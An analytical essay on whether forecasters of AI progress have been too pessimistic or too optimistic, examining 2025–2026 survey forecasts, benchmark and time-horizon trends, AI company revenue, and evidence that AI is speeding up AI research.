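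A second cause is detail, which makes a forecast easier to check but less likely to come true in full. The State of AI Report attributes many of its misses to picking the wrong company or the wrong year for a trend that was real. For instance, the billion-dollar training run it predicted came after the deadline. The AI 2027 scenario had a similar problem in its account of Chinese politics.

The most common mistake was to assume that once AI could do something, people would soon get the full benefit. In early 2025 the best AI systems could solve about 72% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, yet similar systems slowed experienced programmers down. AI agents could make purchases by late 2025, but a year later no major retailer had reported getting as much as 5% of its online sales from them. Amodei's claim about code came true much sooner inside an AI company than outside.

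OpenAI earned slightly more than the AI 2027 scenario predicted, but that doesn't necessarily contradict this, because people pay for what they believe will help them. The programmers in METR's trial thought AI had saved them 20% of their time when their work had actually taken 19% longer, so a company could sell them a subscription well before its product made them faster.

The SWE-bench forecast doesn't fit this pattern, because it was only about capability. It predicted a score of 85% within months, which was ambitious for a test where scores level off at around 90%. Respondents to the survey that Epoch AI examined made a similar mistake about the same benchmark.

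### Overcorrection or long-standing optimism?

These misses would count as overcorrection only if the same people had earlier expected too little progress, raised their forecasts because of that, and then expected too much. There is little sign that this happened. Kokotajlo was already writing scenarios of rapid AI progress in 2021, when most forecasters expected much less. Musk and Amodei have expected fast progress for years, and the experts in METR's trial have no earlier record to compare.

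Lifland comes closest, having moved several dates earlier after AI's surprising results on the MATH benchmark in 2022. But Lifland's median forecast of 2030 for AI that outperforms the best programmers was much later than the scenario's date, and by late 2026 Lifland's group thought that even 2030 was probably too late. This suggests that the adjustment after 2022 was, if anything, too small.

The overestimates mostly came from people who were already more optimistic than others, or who were asked about AI's practical value instead of its test scores. These overestimates are a good reason not to apply the correction for superforecasters' past underestimates to the AI Futures Project's forecasts or to predictions about productivity. They don't show that superforecasters have started to expect too much.

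## Have recent forecasts already caught up?

Forecasters can learn, so a correction should rest mainly on their recent errors. Suppose a group's forecasts in 2021 were 15 points too low on average, and the group has since raised its forecasts by 12 points. Adding another 3 points would remove the remaining bias, but adding the full 15 would make the next forecasts 12 points too high. The 2021 errors alone can't show which correction is right, because they don't reflect what the group has learned since.

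There are few recent forecast errors to study. A forecast is useful here only if it was made after AI had beaten expectations on MATH and MMLU, and if its outcome is known. That mostly leaves forecasts for the end of 2025 and some for 2026.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, an online publication about AI, ran the survey for the end of 2025 that Epoch AI examined, and began collecting forecasts in December 2024. The table gives the median forecasts of the survey's 421 respondents and the full results. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised two of the starting scores.

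| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 |
| OSWorld (computer chores) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 |
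| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | +$14.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | −1.4 |

Among the benchmarks, forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Some respondents called the test hard without extrapolating its past scores. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores, since skill at hacking would attract scrutiny. On OSWorld, the more cautious respondents thought the tasks depended on vision, a weak point of language models, but AI can do many of them without looking at the screen.

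Small changes in the grading would change this assessment. The first published OSWorld result was 66.3%, and the later correction to 72.6% doubled the forecast error. The RE-Bench result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher.

The median forecast for FrontierMath was very accurate partly because two errors cancelled out. The median was about 30% below the eventual result among respondents who answered before o3, and about 10% above it among those who answered after. The second group had just seen the record jump from 2% to about 24%, and they slightly overcorrected.

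Respondents could also give 80% ranges. On the five benchmarks, about 81% of these ranges contained the result, almost exactly the intended share (though the OSWorld figure may date from before the correction). These respondents therefore didn't generally need to widen their ranges on benchmarks, although five results are too few to be sure. On revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the result.

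Respondents underestimated revenue partly because they were given an outdated starting figure. AI Digest gave them a figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The outdated figure explains about two fifths of the miss. The rest came from revenue growing about 4.8-fold in a year, when many respondents had extrapolated twofold or threefold growth.

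AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. Respondents gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance of the same rise in the rating for models' ability to act autonomously, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three happened. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score that forecast.) The forecasts implied a 12% chance of all three rises if they were independent, and 30% if they were as closely linked as possible. This is weak evidence of underestimation. Respondents doubted that AI could give people with only basic training meaningful help with such weapons, and they were apparently wrong.

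### Who took the survey

AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. About 73% of them had some professional or academic experience with AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (machines better and cheaper than people at every task) by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Three quarters saw a more than 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. These respondents already expected very fast progress, so their accuracy on benchmarks is weak evidence of how accurate forecasters who expected less were.

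Within the group, people who expected such machines by 2030 tended to make higher benchmark forecasts than the others, but the two camps were about equally accurate. On the benchmark questions, people with shorter timelines scored −0.014 on average and those with longer timelines scored +0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ran from around −6 to 2. Two equally skilled groups would differ by at least that much about 39% of the time.

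Respondents were about right on benchmarks, but this doesn't show that the world is on track for their median date of 2030, because people with later dates forecast the benchmarks just as well. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes that conclusion as naive. Some people with long timelines don't expect benchmark scores to rise slowly, but they think high scores are weaker evidence that AI is close to replacing workers. Epoch AI gives this as a key difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that the most advanced AI is decades away.

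AI Futures Project staff did well among the 413 ranked forecasters. Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. They beat the median forecast on Cybench, which was too low. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified and the other two on RE-Bench, in each case because their forecasts were too high.

AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. It closed on 25 January. The forecasts are for the end of the year, so a full comparison won't be possible until then.

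### What the expert panel expected

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys experts (highly cited scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists), superforecasters and members of the public. In the summer of 2025, its experts forecast AI's score on FrontierMath. Murphy and colleagues report median forecasts of 31% for the end of 2025, 55% for the end of 2027 and 75% for the end of 2030. AI scored 40.7% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026, passing the 2027 forecast at least 15 months early and the 2030 forecast more than four years early.

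The ranges were too narrow to cover this. A typical expert gave a 25% chance that the score would exceed 70% by the end of 2027, and the same chance that it would exceed 93% by the end of 2030. The public expected even less, with medians of 27%, 38% and 50%.

The experts could have learned from the earlier misses, and some did. One pointed out that MATH scores had risen from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023 and 90% in 2024, and thought a similar jump to 70 or 80% on FrontierMath was plausible by 2028. But many of those with low forecasts thought the fastest progress was already over.

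LEAP's experts made their forecasts about half a year later than many of AI Digest's respondents did, but LEAP's median forecast for 2025 was 9 points lower. Different starting figures may explain part of the gap. AI Digest used OpenAI's own result of about 24% for o3, while LEAP gave its panel 19%, the best result in Epoch AI's tests at the time.

The panel forecast a score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, and GPT-5.2 soon scored 33%. A reader noted in a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's post that the hard section had only 15 problems. The forecast was therefore too low by only about three problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the leading models before it had solved one each, and three between them.

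LEAP's most recent test concerns METR's 80% time horizon. The best measured horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The table shows the median forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* and the doubling time that each forecast for the end of 2026 implies.

| Group | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Implied doubling time | Year of an 8-hour horizon |
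|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | about 7 months | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | about 7 months | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | about 8 months | 2037 |

A seven-month doubling time matches the long-run trend METR reported in 2025, but horizons had recently been growing faster. If the 80% horizon had doubled every four months from April, it would have reached about 6.4 hours by the end of the year.

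On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The public's forecast for December was already too low. The horizon needed to rise only another 10 to 13% to reach the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts, which would take about a month even at the doubling time they predicted. METR's November update found that progress had continued, so the median forecasts will almost certainly prove too low.

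The experts' forecast for an 8-hour horizon is harder to defend. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030 means a doubling time of roughly two and a half to three years. So the median expert expected the trend to continue for eight months and then slow to about a quarter of its former speed. Fithian found that beyond about 30 minutes, each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds a roughly constant amount of difficulty for AI, so longer tasks don't seem to become disproportionately hard.

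Imprecise measurements are a bigger problem for scoring these forecasts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. A systematic error in those human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so it's safer to score forecasts on growth than on the number of hours. The experts predicted that the horizon would become 2.3 times as long in eight months, and within three weeks it was 2.1 times as long.

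The longest time horizon METR has reported can also lag behind what AI can do, because METR measures some models late and skips others. This lag makes forecasts of the longest reported horizon look more optimistic than they were, so it can't explain why a forecast was too low.

### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, 277 LEAP experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives medians of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the 2030 figure at 50% or more, and another quarter at 10% or less.

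In September 2026, about a year after the survey closed, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In November, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, settled a second problem on the list.

This seems like an enormous miss, but the question resolves according to reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which runs the prize. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Clay accepts a solution only after it has appeared in a suitable publication, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. For the only problem solved before 2026, the wait was over seven years.

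Dan Mayland, the superforecaster of the title, gave only a 2% chance for 2027 because of the two-year rule, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. On Mayland's reading of the rule, a solution published in September 2026 can't count before September 2028, so the 2027 question will resolve as "no". If the institute takes as long as it did last time, so will the 2030 question. The panel's forecasts could then be scored as too optimistic, even though AI solved the problems sooner than most of its members thought likely.

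If the experts fully allowed for the two-year wait, their 20% for 2030 meant a 20% chance of a published solution by the end of 2028. Assuming the chance was the same each month, that implies a chance of between 6 and 7% in the first year. If they ignored the wait, their 10% for 2027 implies between 4 and 5% for the first year. Either way, the median expert gave roughly a one-in-20 chance of a solution in the first year, which is what happened.

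One such event proves little about calibration, since one-in-20 events do happen. But many experts justified their low forecasts with mistaken claims about AI. They argued that models of the current kind could apply known techniques but couldn't supply the deep new ideas these problems needed. In June 2025 the Clay Institute's president said AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems.

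Those with high forecasts often relied on a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He said in January 2025 that DeepMind and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. A different company solved it about two months after that period ended. Mayland had expected other forecasters to give the statement more weight than they did.

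Forecasters on Metaculus (2024) answered a stricter question, which requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Their median was December 2035, and they gave a 26.5% chance of it happening before 2030. Only 17 people took part, and because journals take time to publish, their dates are again later than when they expect an AI to produce the proof.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

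Ajeya Cotra came third in AI Digest's survey for 2025. Cotra explained on Planned Obsolescence that these forecasts were still too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, and that the revenue forecast of $17 billion was far too low. In January 2026, Cotra published new forecasts for the end of that year.

| Quantity | Latest value in January | Median for December | 20th to 80th percentile |
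|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours |
| Epoch AI's index of 37 benchmarks | 154 | 169 | not given |
| Annualised revenue of the same three companies | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60–300 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top issue | 1% | 2% | 1–7% |

Epoch AI's index had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so a forecast of 169 continued the trend. Cotra took that forecast to imply a FrontierMath score of about 85%, but guessed the actual score would be closer to 80% because progress slows near the top of a benchmark. By September the score was already well above both figures.

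The time-horizon forecast seemed too low by early March, after METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives more direct evidence of the model's abilities. METR's collection had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

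The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, so we should check how much Cotra's conclusion depends on it. Ten months of growth from 12 hours leads to about 32 hours with a seven-month doubling time and 68 hours with a four-month one. Starting from 5.3 hours, the low end of METR's confidence interval, the results are about 14 and 30 hours. Cotra's median of 24 hours is too low in three of these four cases. The exception requires both that the model was much weaker than METR estimated and that growth then returned to the slower trend.

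Cotra's new guess of over 100 hours is still a forecast, and METR may never be able to check it precisely. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Among long tasks, difficulty may also increase more slowly than length. Cotra points out that people can usually split a month of software work into pieces that take a few days each. An AI that could reliably divide up the work and complete the pieces might quite suddenly go from doing tasks that take people days to doing tasks that take them months.

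Other specialists were surprised in the same months. The Redwood Research author who roughly doubled their estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 had expected time horizons to be about four times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, but they turned out to be around 20 times longer. The author had also expected AI to progress a little more slowly in 2026 than in 2025, but now expected faster progress in 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that AI agents' progress in coding had exceeded their expectations too. Because of Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo cut the estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for fully automated coding from three years to one.

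The evidence was mixed. The Redwood author found that AI's judgment was improving much more slowly than its ability to carry out long tasks. Newsroom America reported that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November tests, which supports this finding. Cotra kept the estimated chance of nearly full automation of AI research during 2026 at 10%, after hearing from other forecasters that it was a bit high.

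Another of Cotra's forecasts seems to have failed in the autumn. In January, Cotra was about 80% sure that at the end of the year AI would still be unable to write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. The Navier–Stokes solution surely meets that standard. Writing such a paper was one of five tasks that Cotra thought AI would probably still fail at, and Cotra expected to be wrong about one of the five.

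As with the Olympiad question, the first errors to appear for 2026 will be underestimates, because nobody can show that a forecast was too high until the year ends. Cotra's forecasts for revenue and public concern could still turn out too high or too low.

### Where the errors still lean

Specialists who already expected fast progress haven't consistently erred in one direction on benchmarks. Cotra and some of the AI Futures Project's staff slightly overestimated progress for 2025, then underestimated it in early 2026. Correcting Cotra's 2026 benchmark forecasts for the previous year's errors would have lowered them and made the misses larger. The specialists' surprises in 2026 also came from the same few models, so together they provide little more evidence than a single surprise would.

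The LEAP experts' errors are more persistent. Their forecasts were too low on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro in 2025, and again on time horizons and the Millennium Prize problems in 2026. They made new forecasts each time, so one unexpectedly good year can't explain all the misses. The misses are related, since all four questions concern mathematics or programming, but together they are good evidence that the typical expert still underestimates AI progress in these two fields.

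Revenue is the one quantity that even the optimists clearly underestimated in 2025, though an outdated starting figure made their error larger.

Superforecasters were much more conservative than experts in 2022, but the gap has narrowed. Superforecasters' median forecast for a Millennium Prize solution by 2030 was 20.5%, and experts' was 20.4%. Superforecasters now expect the 8-hour time horizon two years earlier than experts do. When the groups disagreed in LEAP's late-2025 survey, experts still tended to predict more progress. But a correction based on the 2022 tournament is out of date, because it would raise superforecasters' forecasts much more than experts'.

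## Will the conditions behind past underprediction last?

The past bias will continue only if both its causes in the world and the forecasters' habits persist. For example, if forecasters underestimated progress because spending grew faster than they expected, spending must keep growing that fast and they must keep expecting slower growth.

Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows how the two parts interact. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The table gives the signed error of a one-year forecast in four cases.

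| | Index rises 15 points | Index rises 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters expect 8 | +7 | 0 |
| Forecasters expect 15 | 0 | −7 |

Adding 7 points helps only in the top-left case. It makes the two accurate forecasts too high and changes the error of −7 to −14. The index could also rise by more than 15 points, and then even forecasts from people who had learned from the past would be too low.

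### How fast AI has been improving

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether progress sped up on four measures. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a given date, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then repeated the test with later dates. On three measures (the index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score), the best overall fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

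The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies haven't focused on training for such conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a change could easily have gone undetected.

A likely cause of the speed-up is reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. The developer has a model attempt a problem many times and strengthens whatever led to the successes. This works best in programming and mathematics, where Epoch AI found the acceleration. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that outsiders still know very little about how much such training improves other skills. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he mentions a new test of month-long office projects, on which the best model fully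 completed a task only about 3% of the time.

Estimates differ on how much growth in METR's time horizon has sped up. Epoch AI estimates a 40% acceleration starting in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. Wiblin puts the doubling time since mid-2024 at four months. Over two years, the horizon would grow about 11-fold with a doubling time of seven months, 28-fold with five months and 64-fold with four.

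The capabilities index has kept rising at its faster pace and may have sped up further. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, about 20 points above the best score a year earlier and 5 points above Cotra's forecast for December. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that the score is above the trend for reasoning models but is only a single result.

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has also grown quickly, by about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval of four to six). The revenue to pay for it is now growing even faster. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

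Much of that acceleration comes from a change in the mix of companies. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it, even if neither company's growth rate rises. Forecasters who extend the total at last year's rate will therefore guess too low. This effect will stop once Anthropic makes up most of the total, and the total's growth will then depend mainly on whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year.

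### AI's part in AI research

From August to October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team looked at results from released and unreleased models and data on computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

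The doubling is a rough figure, which ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80%. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling of pace due to AI. METR had more data by then, but it also interpreted the older data less conservatively. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

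The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If AI agents had caused a second acceleration, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as they did before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have sped up once. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later, in which case its pace should now level off. A second speed-up at OpenAI would be strong evidence against this explanation.

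### What TasteVal measured

Besides writing code, AI researchers have to decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested that skill separately, using eight open-ended machine-learning problems, 20 AI models and 24 human experts. The models and experts described their experiments in words, and Claude Opus 4.8 carried out all of them. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best expert attempt became the baseline.

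The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the AI needs 20, the AI's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, while the experts' attempts cost $9,123. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that, with an interval of 1.7 to 5 months.

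The quality of the final results, measured against the expert's, doubled about every 15 months throughout, with no such acceleration. Both findings come from the same attempts. They are compatible because scores usually flatten out as an attempt goes on, so an AI that finishes only slightly ahead of the expert may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier. The three-month figure is the relevant one if a shortage of computing power holds research back, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI will find better ideas.

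Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' submissions for original ideas, and found that every component was already in the literature. The same was true of the human experts' submissions. When they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half. Real research often lacks a clear score, so 2.3 is probably too high for much of it.

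TasteVal gives the researcher a problem, so it can't measure the ability to choose one. AI seems weaker at choosing problems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for a coin flip. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions.

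### Why a feedback loop would defeat extrapolation

If better AI speeds up AI research, the pace of progress depends on how good AI already is. Suppose a capabilities index rose 15 points last year and each year's gain is 20% larger than the one before. A careful forecaster updates every year and predicts that the latest gain will repeat.

| Year | Forecast gain | Actual gain | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
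| 1 | 15 | 18 | +3 |
| 2 | 18 | 21.6 | +3.6 |
| 3 | 21.6 | 25.9 | +4.3 |

This forecaster learns from every error but still guesses too low each time, and the errors grow. Someone who made a single three-year forecast at the start would expect a gain of 45 points, but the actual gain would be about 65.

A feedback loop doesn't have to accelerate, though, because ideas get harder to find. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works through what METR's result would require. Models improve through more computing power and better algorithms. If algorithms normally supply half the progress, they have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. In a simple model where research depends equally on labour and computing power for experiments, tripling the output with the same computing power takes nine times the labour.

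Cotra estimates that initially doubling the speed of progress takes four to nine times as much labour, and perhaps ten times by now, because researchers have used up the easier ideas. AI's contribution must therefore keep growing just to hold progress at the doubled speed, and must grow faster still for progress to accelerate.

The same type of model also gives a reason to doubt the 80% figure. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. In the model Tadepalli uses, doubling that computing power raises the pace by about 37% with no extra labour. Allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. If that is right, much of the speed-up depends on Anthropic continuing to get more chips.

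### What could slow progress down

Some of the recent gains came from letting models reason for longer, and a company can't keep multiplying the length of the reasoning without multiplying the cost. Wiblin cites a Redwood Research analysis that found AI completes METR's tasks for about 3% of what a person would cost, so companies could pay for roughly 30 times as much reasoning before AI became as expensive as people. This would be a one-time gain, and possibly a modest one. In TasteVal, a version of Claude Opus 5.0 made to think longer cost 53% more and used computing power 38% more efficiently. That efficiency gain is worth about six weeks of progress at the recent rate, though the confidence interval included no gain.

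However, falling prices keep making long reasoning more affordable. Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, falling prices would offset a 30-fold increase in cost in about 16 months.

Chip supply looks like a firmer limit. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from a surge in 2023. If the computation used in the largest training run keeps growing fivefold a year, the run must take about twice as large a share of new chips each year, or last longer, or use them more efficiently. A run that took 5% of the supply today would need all of it in a little over four years. (The 5% is invented, but starting from 1% adds only about two years.)

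The AI industry has also grown by taking chip production away from phones, games and ordinary computers. Wiblin expects it to use a huge share of all chips by 2030, after which it can't grow much faster than chip manufacturing. The number of the most advanced chip-making machines is growing by only about 20% a year. The slowdown may not have begun. Epoch AI sees hints that growth in new capacity has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI also finds that the largest data centre's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

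Money could run short sooner. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would need loans, savings or new investors to cover the difference. Wiblin estimates that the industry is spending perhaps $600 billion in 2026 and needs about that much annual revenue for the investment to pay off. OpenAI and Anthropic together were heading for an annual rate of over $200 billion by December. They would reach $600 billion in one year if their revenue tripled annually, but would need almost three years if it grew by 50% a year.

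It is harder to predict when a shortage of data will limit progress, because the timing varies between tasks. Companies can't train on more human writing than exists, but on problems whose answers can be checked, a model can produce new training material by trying repeatedly. That doesn't work nearly as well for running a business, where the results of a decision may take months to appear. I expect data to hold back that kind of work long before it holds back programming.

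Benchmarks can also stop producing surprises while AI keeps improving. Epoch AI finds that they tend to saturate within one to three years. On GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, the best models beat human experts about 40% of the time in September 2025. By July 2026, graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, though by then the graders were AI models. When scores are this close to the maximum, measured underprediction would shrink even if forecasters had learned nothing, and it could return in full on a harder test.

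### Do forecasters still anchor on what AI can do now?

The best-known explanation of the forecasters' part in underprediction comes from an Epoch AI newsletter, *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025). It argues that people picture future AI as a cheaper, better version of today's, with a few related skills added. This works reasonably well for tasks that AI can already partly do, but fails for tasks it can't do at all, because there is no trend to extend.

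Erdil gives several examples. In 2013, the economists Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could do only what a programmer could spell out in rules, shortly before neural networks made that unnecessary. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do doesn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions. In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. He multiplied the share of work exposed to language models (20%) by the share worth automating (23%) and by the savings on each task. All three inputs describe AI as it was at the time, so the estimate leaves out anything AI learns to do later.

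Erdil would instead start from a task's intrinsic difficulty, using the human brain as a guide to the computing power and data it needs. Erdil's diagnosis is more convincing than this remedy, which doesn't reliably prevent underestimates. Cotra's 2020 model also started from the brain, and its estimate of algorithmic progress was far too low. Erdil's own rough calculation gives at least a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, which is not a bold forecast by current standards.

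Many people still had the habit in late 2025. Wiblin recalls that in October, many people thought AI agents would stay unreliable until somebody solved a basic problem, such as how to let a model keep learning after training. Two months later, programmers were handing whole projects to Claude Opus 4.5, although nobody had visibly solved any such problem. The LEAP experts who thought current models couldn't supply the ideas for a Millennium Prize proof made the same kind of mistake.

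Most specialists now forecast by extending trends, as Cotra did for 2026. This avoids the error Erdil describes, but forecasters can still miss changes in the trend itself, and METR's findings at Anthropic surprised several of them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 15 to 30% that year.

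Extending a benchmark trend can also lead people to overestimate progress on ordinary work. Naam compares the 80% time horizons that benchmark trends imply with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The implied horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trends predicted. So specialists underestimate benchmark progress less than they used to, but some of them may now overestimate progress on practical work.

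### Structural breaks

A structural break is a lasting change in how a series behaves, such as the index's change from 8 points a year to 15. Corrections based on errors from before a break can fail badly after it. For example, a forecaster who always expects 12 points a year is 4 points too high before the break, so correcting for past errors means subtracting 4. After the break, the original forecast would have been 3 points too low, so the right correction would be to add 3, and subtracting 4 makes the forecast 7 points too low.

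A forecaster who always expected 5 points a year would be right to adjust upward, but would adjust by too little. Based on the old errors, they would add 3 points when the forecast now needs 10. If progress later returned to 8 points a year, adding 10 would make the forecast 7 points too high.

Breaks in a trend are hard to detect early. Jaffe and Sherburn used a Chow test, which compares how well one line fits the data with how well two separate lines do. Two lines always fit at least as well, and trying many dates makes a lucky fit more likely, so the test has to estimate how often chance alone would produce such a large improvement. For the compute multiplier, with the break at the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, chance would do so less than once in 1,000 tries. For the quality of the final results, it would do so 12 times in 100, which is too often to conclude that anything changed.

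A one-off jump can look like a break in the trend for a while. In early 2026, Claude Mythos advanced Anthropic's internal index by about six months' worth of progress in three months. Wiblin thought in July that this was a one-off gain from training a much larger model, because progress had returned to the old rate with the next model. Mowshowitz argues that this explanation fits only the public models, and that the newer unreleased ones show a sustained speed-up. Forecasters need to change their growth rate for a break, but not for a one-off jump such as Minerva's.

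### Signs that the conditions are ending

Each of the conditions behind fast progress has a trend that people can watch.

| Condition | Sign that it is ending |
|---|---|
| Fast gains on checkable tasks | The capabilities index rises closer to 8 points a year than 15, or METR's doubling time returns to about seven months |
| More computing power | New capacity keeps growing well below 2.5-fold a year once Nvidia's next chips are on sale |
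| More investment | Cloud companies cut their spending plans, or AI revenue grows more slowly than in 2024 |
| AI speeding up AI research | Anthropic's progress slows while its computing power keeps growing |

It would take about a year to tell the fast and slow rates apart with any confidence. After six months, they would produce scores only 3.5 points apart, while Epoch AI's interval for a single leading model, Gemini 3 Pro, spans about 7 points, from 151.5 to 158.4. A new benchmark that stayed unsolved for much longer than three years would also be useful evidence, provided developers were trying to solve it.

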